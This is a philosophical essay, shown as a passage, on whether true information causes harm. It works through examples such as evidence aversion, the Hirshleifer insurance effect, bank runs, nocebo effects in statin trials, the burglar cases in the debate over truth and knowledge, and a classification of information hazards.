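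A learner can have reason to refuse information even if she isn't sure that she will misread it. Suppose the driver worries that she will take the reliable sign to mean the opposite of what it says. She would then make the detour when the bridge is standing and drive on when it is out, which is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 90 = −3.6. Reading the sign correctly is worth 9.6 and ignoring it is worth 6, so she should ignore it if the chance of a misreading is above 3.6/13.2, or about 27 per cent. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people often have good reason to be uncertain how they will respond to evidence, and that rationality can then require them to refuse evidence that is free and relevant. These cases are consistent with the view that error does the harm, because it is the driver's misreading that would send her into the river.

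Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that some careful reasoners would pay to avoid free evidence, and in this case it is harder to say who or what is at fault. This can happen, for example, when a reasoner's probabilities are not exact. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin but not shown it to Ann, who is offered a bet that wins her 6 if it landed heads and loses her 4 if it landed tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her, so she wants to take it. She has almost no idea whether it rained yesterday in a distant town, and will say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend who has seen the coin and the weather report offers to tell her whether the two "match", meaning heads with rain or tails without it.

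If he says they match, heads becomes exactly as probable as rain, so its probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. If he says they don't match, heads becomes as probable as no rain, which gives the same range. Suppose Ann judges a bet by its lowest possible expected value. For this bet, that is now 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −3, so she will turn it down whatever he says. She can foresee this, and would pay him anything up to 1 to keep quiet. His statement would be true, and she would apply her rule correctly. Whether the case shows that truth itself can be harmful depends on whether her rule is a mistake, and decision theorists disagree about that.

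Decision theorists also disagree about how to measure the value of an act, and Skyrms shows that this affects whether the theorem holds. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A psychologist has put the million there only if her test predicted that the subject would take only the opaque box. Evidential decision theory recommends doing that, because it is evidence that the million is inside. Suppose the psychologist first offers a free look inside, and her predictions are as accurate for people who look as for people who don't. After looking, the subject will take both boxes whatever he sees, since that gets him an extra $1,000. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so an evidential theorist will presumably refuse to look. The theorem does hold for causal decision theory, which values an act by what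 it brings about. On that theory looking does no harm, since the money is already either there or not.

Finally, getting evidence can involve a loss. The reliable sign is worth 3.6 to the driver, so if the detour to read it lost her 4, she would do better not to read it. This is hardly an objection to truth, since she loses the same amount on the detour whatever the sign says. Even when getting evidence involves no such loss, a person can be trapped by postponing her decision to collect it. As Skyrms remarks, if there were always more evidence to be had and she always waited for it, she would never act.

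### Two farmers and a forecast

Insurance is the clearest case of free, accurate information that harms people who make no mistakes. Bostrom describes how shared knowledge could ruin an insurance market. For example, imagine two farmers who know that one of them will earn 100 this year and the other nothing, with equal chances for each. Each farmer's utility is the square root of income, so each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. If they agree in advance to pool their income, each gets 50, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

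Now suppose a perfect forecast reveals, before they sign, whose crop will fail. The lucky farmer has no selfish reason to sign, so he keeps his 100 and the other gets nothing. Before the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A certain income of 25 has the same utility, so each farmer would give up as much as half of his 50 to prevent the forecast.

| Who hears the forecast before the contract | First farmer's expected utility | Second farmer's expected utility |
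|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first, in secret | 8.54 | 3.54 |

In the last row, the first farmer learns the forecast and the second doesn't suspect it. The first agrees to pool only if his own crop is going to fail. Because the second farmer doesn't react, the first gains from knowing, as the theorem predicts, but the second loses more than the first gains. If the second farmer finds out that the first has heard the forecast, he would take an offer to pool as a sign that the first farmer's crop is going to fail and refuse it, and both would be back to 5.

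The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), described how a true announcement can harm a whole market. He imagined people who own claims to corn that pay out in different states of the world, such as good and bad weather. If somebody announces the true state before they trade, those with the wrong claims lose the chance to spread their risk and are ruined. Hirshleifer concluded that people who dislike risk would together pay a knowledgeable outsider to say nothing until they had traded. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with having the idea first.

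The harm depends on timing. If the farmers have already signed a binding contract, the forecast can't hurt them, because each will get 50 whatever it says. Hirshleifer himself thought it more realistic to assume that people have traded before the news comes out. The harm also depends on the farmers being unable to do anything useful with the news. Suppose a farmer who knows his usual crop will fail can plant a hardier one instead. The forecast still stops the farmers from pooling their risk, but it saves part of the harvest. If the hardier crop earns more than about 17, both farmers are better off, in expectation, with the forecast. *The Two Faces of Information* presents an economic model of the same trade-off, in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to insure one another. When insurance would have been the better protection,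 even precise and free information can leave society worse off.

Some people seem to avoid information for this reason. Hatchondo cites a survey of people from families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 per cent declined a free test for the gene. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. The survey doesn't show how many would have taken the test if their insurance had been safe, and some may have declined because they dreaded the result.

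A defender of truth can't explain the farmers' loss the way she explained Harry's. Once the forecast is out, both farmers know everything that matters and neither reasons badly, so no further truth would remedy the loss. She could blame the lucky farmer's selfishness or the farmers' failure to sign sooner. Both were necessary for the harm, but so was the forecast, and the same farmers with the same motives would have been better off, in expectation, if nobody had announced it.

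### Harmful truths that nobody can pick out in advance

The theorem still holds for someone who chooses alone, cares only about the results, reasons perfectly and gives up nothing to get evidence. She has no reason to refuse that evidence. But the guarantee applies to her expectation before she looks, averaged over everything she might find. She could still learn something true and die as a result, as Harry would have done.

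A person can't improve on the average result of learning truths by looking only at the helpful ones, since she would need more evidence to tell which those were. Loewer makes this point against Stich's substitute for truth. Harry's plane leaves at eight and is going to crash, so he would be better off believing that it leaves at nine. But if he learned that he would be better off believing this, he would in effect have learned that the plane was going to crash, and he could stay at home without believing anything false. Somebody else might know about the danger, though. A mechanic who had found the fault, and whom nobody would listen to, could save Harry's life by letting him go on thinking that the plane left at nine.

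## The view that consequences depend on what is believed, true or not

Harry misses his plane because he believes that it leaves at nine. If it really did leave at nine, he would set the same alarm and leave home at the same time. Until a person discovers that a belief is false, she acts on it just as she would if it were true. So perhaps it is a mistake to ask whether truth or error causes the harm, because a belief has its effects whether or not it is true.

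More exactly, the claim is that truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a message to have consequences. This is a claim about messages and beliefs, not facts. The driver takes the same detour whether the report about the bridge is true or false, so truth isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because a true report has no effect on somebody who never hears it or doesn't believe it. It may have little effect even on somebody who does believe it, such as Ben with his email about the closed bridge.

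This is hard to deny, but it is weaker than it sounds, because something can be neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome and still make a great difference to it, as smoking does to lung cancer. A stronger version is that, given what people believe, the truth of their beliefs makes no further difference to what happens to them. That can't be right in general, because two drivers who are equally sure that a bridge is standing will fare very differently if only one of them is right. But it may hold for some consequences, and bank runs and the nocebo effect seem like good candidates.

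### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) quoted a sentence from the sociologist W. I. Thomas and called it a theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Everyday Sociology Blog's *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (2019) also credits Dorothy Swaine Thomas. According to Merton, people respond to what a situation means to them as well as to its objective features, and this meaning then determines what they do and some of what follows.

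Merton's main example is a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is flourishing, but two dozen factory workers hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue at its counters. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. The person who spread the rumour can then point to the bank's failure as proof that he was right. Merton adds that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

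Merton was more interested in racial discrimination than in banks. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of most jobs, thousands of Black workers took jobs that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to the unionists to confirm their opinion. Merton's evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking is that the strikebreaking practically disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black members.

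Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a test: the belief must cause the behaviour, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs doubts that another of Merton's examples passes. White Americans gave Black children worse schools, supposedly because they believed the children were less intelligent, and the children then did worse. But if the belief was mainly an excuse for hatred and fear, correcting it would have left the schools as they were. It is therefore hard to explain consequences by beliefs, since people also adopt beliefs to justify what they would have done anyway.

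### A hundred depositors

A numerical example shows the logic of a run. Suppose 100 depositors have each put 1 into a bank, and the bank has invested all of it. If everyone waits for the investments to mature, the investments pay 120 and each depositor gets 1.2. If the bank has to sell everything early, it raises only 80. Anyone who withdraws early gets 1, as long as the bank has something left to sell.

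To pay each early withdrawal, the bank must sell investments that it bought for 1.25. If k people withdraw, it keeps 100 − 1.25k of its investments, which grow by a fifth and go to the 100 − k people who waited. Each of them gets

1.2 × (100 − 1.25k) / (100 − k).

| How many of the others withdraw | What a depositor gets if she waits | What she gets if she withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
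| 20 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.80 on average |

In the last row, 100 people want 1 each and the bank has 80, so what she gets depends on her place in the queue. She does best to wait if fewer than 40 of the others withdraw, and to withdraw if more than 40 do. So if all the depositors expect the others to wait, they all wait and share 120, but if they expect the others to withdraw, they all withdraw and share 80. The investments are the same in both cases, so the depositors lose a third of their money because of what they expect of one another.

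Merton's depositors believed something false about the bank, but a run doesn't require a false belief. A depositor who knows that the bank's investments are sound should still withdraw her money if she expects the others to withdraw theirs. Whether the depositors all expect a run or all expect one another to wait, they will be correct. Someone who holds that harm comes from error can't find an error in either case, and advising the depositors to believe only what is true wouldn't tell them which to expect. A true remark that there is a queue outside the bank could even start the run.

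The depositor can have reason to withdraw even if she doesn't believe that a run is coming. Suppose she thinks that either all the others will withdraw, with probability q, or none of them will. Withdrawing is then worth 0.8q + (1 − q) to her, and waiting is worth 1.2(1 − q), so she should withdraw if q is more than one in five. If she puts q at one in four, she thinks a run is unlikely but should still withdraw. Biggs makes the same point about real depositors, who lose little by withdrawing from a sound bank and everything by staying in a bad one. They may therefore act out of fear or a modest degree of suspicion. The view that consequences depend on belief is plausible here only if "belief" includes such degrees of confidence.

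Merton thought his parable of a sound bank destroyed by a false rumour helped to explain the failure of hundreds of banks in the 1930s, but the historical evidence is mostly against him. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compiled a database of 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. They found that strong banks did suffer runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but that usually only weak banks failed as a result. They estimate, according to an article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that fewer than 8 per cent of the banks that failed before federal deposit insurance could plausibly have been solvent and brought down by a run.

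According to Correia and colleagues, strong banks survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. The bank with 100 depositors could do the same. If it announced that it would pay out no more than 30 before the investments matured, the people who waited would get at least 1.07 each, and nobody would have a reason to hurry. Or another bank, after checking the investments, could lend it 100 to pay off every depositor and be repaid out of the 120. Neither remedy would work if the investments really had lost most of their value. So the truth about the investments affects the outcome, even though each depositor decides whether to run based only on what she expects.

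As the rescued bank shows, a belief can also cause events that make it false. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" and mentions it only in a footnote. If a rumour of collapse led a bank to borrow so much cash that it could no longer collapse, the rumour would have had large consequences and become less accurate.

### Random results from a genetic test

Because most beliefs match the facts, it is hard to tell whether the belief or the fact caused what happened next. If someone learns that she has a gene for poor stamina and then runs badly, either the gene or the news may have slowed her down. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving people test results chosen at random.

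*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments at Stanford University. The researchers used saliva samples to establish which version of a gene each participant had. In one experiment, 116 people ran on a treadmill until they were exhausted. A week later, each received a randomly assigned "high-risk" or "protective" result, read a pamphlet on how the gene affects exercise, and ran again. In the other, 107 people fasted overnight, drank a 480-calorie shake and gave blood, then did the same a week later after receiving a random result for a gene linked to obesity. The high-risk report described this gene as making people feel less full after a meal.

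People given bad news about exercise gave up 22 seconds earlier than in their first test, which had lasted about 16 minutes. At their peak they also breathed about 2 litres less air per minute, down from 115. People given good news ran for as long as before but took 47 seconds longer to find it hard. In the other experiment, people given good news felt fuller after the second shake, and their level of GLP-1, a hormone that signals fullness, rose about two and a half times as much as after the first. Bad news about this gene made little difference.

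The next table compares these changes with the differences associated with the real genes. All the figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people varied in the first test.

| Measure | Change after "high-risk" result | Change after "protective" result | Difference between people who really had the protective and high-risk versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ratio of carbon dioxide breathed out to oxygen taken in | −0.34 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
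| Time until exhaustion | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Rise in GLP-1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Fullness | −0.02 | 0.44 | −0.07 |

The message had a larger effect than the gene on three of the four measures. The gene seems to have mattered more for the fourth, time until exhaustion, although none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

A less well-known finding bears most directly on truth. The researchers assigned the genetic results at random, so some participants received one that matched their real gene. The difference in running time between the two messages was 0.23 minutes among people who really had the high-risk version, 0.30 minutes among those with the protective version, and 0.58 minutes among those with one copy of each. These figures don't differ significantly, and the message's effect on nearly every other measure didn't depend significantly on the real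 gene either. The bolder version of the claim predicts this, but the groups were small enough to conceal a fair-sized difference. Even the participants whose results were correct held a true belief only by luck, like the driver who misread the sign.

Some of the bodily changes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Before anyone had received a result, GLP-1 rose by 11.6 picograms per millilitre in the people who would later get good news and by 20.3 in the others. Afterwards, it rose by 29.3 and 22.7. By chance, the first group had started with an unusually small rise, and such a group tends to move back towards the average regardless of what people are told. On the treadmill, both breathing measures increase with effort, so they may have peaked lower partly because discouraged people stopped sooner. Since everyone got either good or bad news, the experiments can't show how people would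 have done on the second test with no news.

A more recent experiment found changes in feelings but not in the body. Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, took cheek swabs from 76 people in Hamburg, mostly psychology students, and pretended to analyse their DNA. They told one group that its members were genetically very susceptible to stress, a second that they were not, and a third that they were not but had a high risk of diabetes. Everyone then gave a speech in a mock job interview and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17 in front of two stony-faced judges.

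The people who thought they were susceptible to stress were more concerned about their results than either of the other groups. They were also more restless than the low-stress group just after the news, and more restless than the diabetes group just after the interview. The interview raised their heart rate, blood pressure and level of cortisol, a stress hormone, but the news made no significant difference to any of the three. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Participants may also have trusted their own experience of stress more than the test. The first group's average agreement that they were genetically sensitive to stress was only 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5.

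The diabetes group believed their bad news more firmly, at 3.7, but were less concerned about their results, at 1.9 compared with 2.8. So how firmly people believe something is a poor guide to how much it distresses them. Part of the reason is presumably that the participants were about 22 and diabetes was a distant prospect, whereas the interview was a few minutes away.

### Side effects without the drug

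The nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps to produce it, is the best evidence that people can suffer harm even when the thing they blame for it is absent. According to the review *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*, the term dates from 1961 and originally described symptoms that people reported after taking inert tablets in clinical trials.

Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin*, report a trial called SAMSON. It enrolled 60 people who had given up statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, because of symptoms that came on within two weeks. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty, in random order. Every day the participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a smartphone. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo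 and 16.3 on the statin. Dividing the increase on placebo by the increase on the statin gives the "nocebo ratio":

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.90.

About nine tenths of the extra symptoms on statins therefore also occurred on placebo tablets. Participants stopped early because of symptoms in 46 of 213 statin months and 38 of 221 placebo months, and the symptoms faded equally fast after stopping either tablet. So a patient who notices that her aches go away whenever she stops taking the drug has learned almost nothing about whether the drug caused them.

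The figure of 0.90 needs some caution. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each patient, but some patients had no more symptoms on the statin than without tablets, so the individual ratios were meaningless. Their average was 2.2, with a margin of error of more than 60 either way. An independent statistician advised pooling the scores instead. The ratio also applies only to people like those in the trial, who had already had bad experiences with statins and had good reason to expect another. People who have never had trouble with the drug might show a much smaller nocebo effect. StatinWISE, a trial of 200 patients, also found little difference between statin and placebo. But *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares the two trials and shows that StatinWISE had no months without tablets, so it couldn't distinguish a nocebo effect from ordinary aches.

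The SAMSON patients knew that some of their tablets were placebos. A patient who felt ill in a placebo month thought at most that she might be taking a statin, which was reasonable, so her suffering did not depend on a false belief that she was taking one. Believing that something was possible was enough, as it was for the depositors. Research on pain relief suggests that certainty may have a stronger effect. Biggs reports that placebos reduced pain by 0.27 standard deviations in ordinary trials, where patients know they may be getting a placebo, and by 0.85 in experiments that assured them the treatment worked.

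True beliefs produce such symptoms too. Howard and colleagues cite a large trial in which people on statins reported no more symptoms than people on placebo while neither group knew what it was taking. A difference appeared only after the patients on statins found out. They had been taking the drug all along, so learning the truth apparently made them feel worse.

Recent evidence confirms that statins cause few of the problems people attribute to them. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 double-blind trials with 123,940 participants. Apart from muscle problems and diabetes, which the researchers had studied before, statin labels listed 66 possible side effects. Only four were significantly more common on the drug: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine and swelling from retained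 fluid. Memory loss, depression and disturbed sleep were not among them.

Statins cause muscle symptoms in only about 1 per cent of patients, mostly in the first year. But *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* describes a registry in which 27 per cent of older statin users and 33 per cent of younger ones reported muscle pain. The nocebo effect doesn't explain all of the difference, because many people of that age have aches anyway. According to the same paper, trials tend to report fewer symptoms than doctors see in practice, partly because some trials exclude patients who react badly in a preliminary phase.

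### True estimates that change very little

If a message can be true and still have no consequences, we should find cases where people receive accurate, important information and carry on as before. Trials of risk communication provide many. In *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, Godino, van Sluijs and colleagues (2016) gave 569 healthy middle-aged adults in the east of England advice on how to avoid type 2 diabetes. A third of them got only the advice. The others also got a personal estimate of their lifetime risk, based either on their genes or on things like weight, age and family history.

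Eight weeks later, wearable monitors showed no significant difference in physical activity between the groups. The trial was large enough to detect a difference equivalent to 20 to 25 minutes of walking a day. The estimates also did not significantly affect people's diet, weight, worry or anxiety.

The participants at least partly believed the estimates they were given. At the start they put their risk at about 39 per cent on average, whereas the estimates averaged 18 per cent when based on genes and 24 per cent when based on the other factors. People lowered their own figure to about 33 per cent immediately after seeing an estimate, and eight weeks later they were still more accurate than those who had received only advice. The news was good for most of them, which may be why it worried nobody. But people with high estimates became no more active than people with low ones.

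This result is awkward for the view that consequences depend on belief, and for anyone who expects the truth to improve people's behaviour. The participants' beliefs changed slightly, but this had almost no effect. A belief about diabetes leads to exercise only in someone who cares enough about diabetes, has the time and can break her habits. So belief, like truth, isn't sufficient for consequences. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they hold that belief matters more than truth, not that it always has an effect. But knowing whether people accept a message isn't enough to predict its effects.

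Other studies have had similar results. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, reviewed 18 studies of what people do when they learn their genetic risk of a disease. They found no significant effect on smoking, diet, exercise or any other behaviour they examined, and no increase in depression or anxiety. Most of the studies were of low quality, and one was Godino and colleagues' trial, so the review is not fully independent of it. The review also left out diseases that people can't prevent, such as Huntington's disease, where news of a high risk might be much more distressing.

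Comparing these trials with the Stanford experiments does not show that false information affects people more than true information. The people at Stanford read an alarming or flattering report, with a risk 70 per cent above or below normal, and took a relevant test within the hour, whereas the people in England received a sober estimate and went home for eight weeks. A false estimate delivered in the same sober way might have had as little effect.

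### What the experiments leave out

The clearest gap in the evidence is how these effects develop over time. According to Stanford News, the people in Turnwald and colleagues' study held a possibly false belief for only an hour before the researchers told them the truth. Ethics committees won't let researchers deceive people about their health for years, so studies of lasting effects have to use real results, as some research on Alzheimer's risk does. A woman who believed for ten years that exercise did her little good might give it up, or she might learn from exercising that she was wrong. Teachers' expectations of their pupils are a rare case with long-term data, and Biggs reports that the effects of these expectations seem to fade over the years rather than build up.

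An experiment cannot show how common harmful false beliefs are, because the experimenter supplies them. Teachers' expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier test scores, so mistaken expectations might explain little of what happens in schools, even if they have a powerful effect when they occur.

The experiments also measured only things that an expectation can change by itself, such as aches, restlessness, effort and perhaps a hormone. Turnwald and colleagues did not follow their participants to see who became obese. But many of the harms that people fear from information occur only if the belief is true, or only if it is false. For example, a burglar who is wrong about which house has money in the safe will find none to steal.

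Reith and colleagues recount that in 2012 and 2013 researchers published misleading claims that statins caused side effects in about a fifth of patients. An analysis of prescriptions estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom stopped taking statins over the following winter, and that this could lead to between 2,000 and 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events within a decade. The patients stopped because of what they believed, and they would have done the same if it had been true. But stopping put them in danger only because statins do prevent heart attacks, so the harm depended on the drugs' actual effects as well as on the belief.

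## When the truth of a belief changes the outcome

A locksmith sells two burglars, Dan and Ed, the codes to safes in two different houses. Both men trust him completely. Dan's code is correct, but Ed's is wrong because the safe's owner has changed the last digit. Each man breaks a window, goes straight to the safe and types his four digits. Dan leaves with the owner's savings and Ed leaves with nothing.

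The burglars were equally confident and did the same things, so their confidence and actions can't explain the difference in what they stole. A blog post, *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009), similarly compares a burglar hunting for a diamond with an exact double who is just as convinced and behaves in the same way, but whose belief has been made false by a freak physical event.

But only the loss of the savings required a correct code. Both owners have a broken window and may sleep badly for months, and those harms followed from what the burglars believed and did.

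This suggests that the truth of a belief matters to a harm when the harm requires the world to match the belief, but not when the reaction to the belief is itself the harm or is enough to cause it. To check a particular case, we can imagine that the belief is false but that the person still holds it and reacts the same way, then ask whether the same harm would follow. For example, the runners in Turnwald and colleagues' experiment tired sooner after receiving a random genetic result, and would have done so whether or not the result was correct.

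A harm can depend on facts about the world without depending on whether the belief that causes it is true. Bostrom imagines a man who does whatever his scripture commands, but doesn't know that it contains the line "Thou shalt drink sea water". If somebody tells him about the line, he will drink sea water and fall ill. He would fall just as ill if the line weren't there and somebody convinced him that it was. The harm depends on what sea water does to people, but not on whether the report about the scripture is true. Other harms happen only if the belief is false, as when a driver falls into a river because she believes that a bridge is standing when it is out.

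### Three contestants

Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, imagines a very easy game show. The host puts a cheque for a million pounds into one of two boxes, X or Y, and a contestant who chooses that box wins the money. Three contestants see the host put the cheque in box X, and all three choose X.

Alison finds the cheque and wins. Bryan loses because somebody has secretly moved the cheque to box Y. Somebody has moved Callum's cheque too, but a billionaire in the audience happens to love box X and is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds.

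Gamester calls an action "psychologically pertinent" to an outcome if the person believes that it will bring the outcome about, and "effectively pertinent" if it really will. Choosing box X was psychologically pertinent to getting rich for all three contestants, which is why they all chose it. It was effectively pertinent only for Alison and Callum. Alison could be expected to succeed because she was right about where the cheque was, but Callum succeeded by coincidence.

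Success here means only that people get what they are trying to get, so true belief helps explain harmful actions in the same way as harmless ones. Dan's success harmed the owner of the safe. Success can also harm the person who achieves it. A true belief about the departure time would have got Harry onto the plane that crashed.

As in Callum's case, a burglar might succeed through a false belief. Suppose he types the wrong code into a safe, thinking it is correct, and the door opens because the owner forgot to lock it. He takes the savings, although this kind of theft normally requires a true belief about the code. The rule must therefore be about what ordinarily happens, since any plan based on a mistake may still succeed by luck. This is enough for judging risks, because a locksmith who sells correct codes can expect far more robberies to follow than one who makes them up.

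### Explaining the theft without mentioning truth

Deflationists about truth hold that calling a proposition true adds nothing beyond asserting it. To say that it is true that the code is 4719 is just to say that the code is 4719. It seems natural to say that Dan succeeded because his belief was true, but deflationists have to explain his success without treating truth as a property that helped to produce it.

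Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, gives such an explanation for a man called Bill who gets a beer by nodding to a bartender. It works equally well for Dan:

1. Dan wants the savings.
2. He believes that typing 4719 will get him the savings.
3. Other things being equal, rational people do what they believe will get them what they want.
4. So Dan types 4719.
5. Typing 4719 will get him the savings.
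6. So Dan gets the savings.

None of the steps refers to truth. To say that Dan's belief was true is just to assert steps 2 and 5 together. Deflationists think the word "true" is useful because it lets people generalise. For example, people can say that true beliefs help people to succeed, even though nobody could list every case in which someone believed that an action would work and it did.

Gamester objects that the same steps fit Callum. He wanted a million pounds, believed that choosing box X would get him the money, and chose box X. Choosing it did get him the money, so he became rich. If that were the whole explanation in both cases, Alison's success would be as much a coincidence as his.

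Gamester compares this with explaining why two people look alike. If the resemblance is a coincidence, we can only explain each person's appearance separately and combine the explanations. If they are related, that account leaves out the most important fact, their family relationship. Similarly, the deflationist has explained why Alison chose the box and why her choice succeeded, but not why the choice she expected to succeed was the one that did.

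The obvious reply is that Alison was right about where the cheque was and Callum wasn't. Her reasons for choosing the box matched the facts that made it a winning choice. Gamester agrees, but he thinks that explaining her success by this match makes truth part of the explanation, which deflationists say it never is.

He also considers whether a third factor might produce beliefs that are both true and useful, so that truth accompanies success without explaining it. Similarly, cars with more safety equipment may be in fewer fatal crashes only because careful drivers buy them. But Alison and Callum can be alike in every respect until somebody moves the cheque, so a factor in their minds or upbringing can't explain why only she could be expected to succeed.

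Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, answers Gamester by distinguishing two senses of "belief", the proposition someone believes and her state of believing it. Wrenn denies that the truth of a proposition explains anything beyond what the corresponding fact explains. But he allows that a state of believing can help explain success because what the person believes is true.

His argument starts from what it is to believe something. A state counts as the belief that there is water in the bucket partly because it disposes a person to act as if there is, which means doing things that would ordinarily succeed if there were. So if someone acts on the belief and there is water in the bucket, she will ordinarily get what she wants. The same goes for any other belief, which gives a general law: if someone acts on the belief that p, and p, then ordinarily she succeeds.

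Wrenn compares this to explaining a ball's acceleration by the law that force equals mass times acceleration. The law shows that this ball and a heavier one accelerate for the same reason. Separate statements about each ball would not show this. Similarly, Alison's success is an instance of the law about belief, while Callum's is not, because no law connects acting on false beliefs with succeeding. English speakers need the word "true" to state the law only because ordinary English has no other convenient way to say "for any p, if someone believes that p, and p".

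This answers the objection about coincidence, provided we can understand "for any p" without already relying on a richer notion of truth. Wrenn admits that philosophers disagree about how to understand that phrase. *Deflationism explanation and because* (2025) defends deflationism against Gamester but concedes that its responses leave some worries, and it ends by proposing a view that is not strictly deflationist. According to *Revenge for Alethic Nihilism* (2024), Gamester has since moved to the more radical view that nothing is true and that talk of truth is a useful pretence.

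Everyone in the dispute can accept that Dan robbed the safe's owner because Dan believed that the code was 4719 and it was. The owner could have prevented the theft by changing the code or tricking Dan into believing a different one, and he would not have needed a theory of truth to do either. The theories differ over whether to add that truth contributed to the theft. Auf der Straße argues that particular truths are valuable but truth as such is not, and a deflationist could likewise say that particular truths are harmful but truth as such is not. The correct code was dangerous in Dan's hands because it opened the safe.

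### The burglar who searches all night

Dan needed only a few seconds at the safe, but many harmful plans take longer, and a person may give up before completing them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson describes a burglar who risks discovery by spending all night ransacking a house. Williamson suggests that the burglar stays because he knows there is a diamond in the house.

Williamson argues that a burglar's all-night search for a diamond is better explained by saying he knew it was in the house than by saying only that he had a true belief that it was. Somebody might have told him that the diamond was under the bed when it was really in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond in the house would still be true, but he would probably look under the bed, find nothing, decide that the story was false and go home. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house has not based his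 belief on a false premise, so he can't be put off by discovering that a premise is false. In suitable circumstances, Williamson claims, he is therefore more likely to search all night than a burglar who has a true belief without knowledge.

In *Knowledge and belief* (2015), Williamson gives the example of a reporter who knocks on a politician's door and gets no answer. If she knew that he was at home, she is likely to keep trying for longer than if she merely had a true belief that he was, and so she is more likely to get her interview.

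How dangerous a piece of information is can depend on the evidence behind it as well as on its truth. A servant who tells a burglar that she saw her employer put the diamond away probably increases the chance of theft more than a stranger who passes on a rumour that happens to be correct.

Critics doubt that knowledge itself explains the burglar's persistence. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, argue that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains it just as well. They add that knowledge doesn't guarantee persistence either, since people can forget what they knew or wrongly talk themselves out of it. McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, imagines a burglar whose belief is confident, true and free of false premises, but could easily have been false. Many philosophers would deny that his belief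 is knowledge, but it is hard to see why he would leave earlier than a burglar who knows.

In *Acting on true belief*, Kipper (2018) also argues that the best explanation mentions only the burglar's beliefs, though he concedes that knowledge explains more if we consider only what was already true before the search. In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins defends Williamson and argues that even if knowledge weren't needed to explain actions, it would still be needed to explain certain emotions.

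Even if the critics are right, little changes for the question of harm. A long search requires a lasting belief, and beliefs commonly last because of knowledge or stubbornness. A burglar who is unshakeably certain that a house contains a diamond when it doesn't may do more damage searching it than one who finds a diamond and leaves, although the owner loses no diamond.

### Seven hazards

The rule divides Bostrom's information hazards by whether the same harm would ordinarily follow if the belief were false, a distinction his own typology does not make.

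| Hazard | Example | If the belief is false | Does the harm require truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | An enemy obtains a design for a weapon | The weapon doesn't work | Yes |
| Enemy hazard | A burglar hears where a family keeps its money | He finds an empty drawer | Yes |
| Belief-constituted value hazard | A woman who wants not to know about her parents' sex life hears about it | She believes the story but doesn't know anything | Yes |
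| Commitment hazard | A woman hears that a blackmailer has her letters | He is bluffing, and she pays anyway | No |
| Knowing-too-much hazard | Neighbours believe that a woman has occult knowledge | They persecute her anyway | No |
| Norm hazard | Honest people hear that bribery is common | Some start paying bribes anyway | No |
| Spoiler hazard | A football fan hears the result before watching the match | He still watches without suspense | No |

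A leaked design or technique has to work before an enemy can use it. If it doesn't work, it may still cause a different harm, such as an explosion in the enemy's workshop. Similarly, a burglar who is wrong about when a family will be out may run into them in the house.

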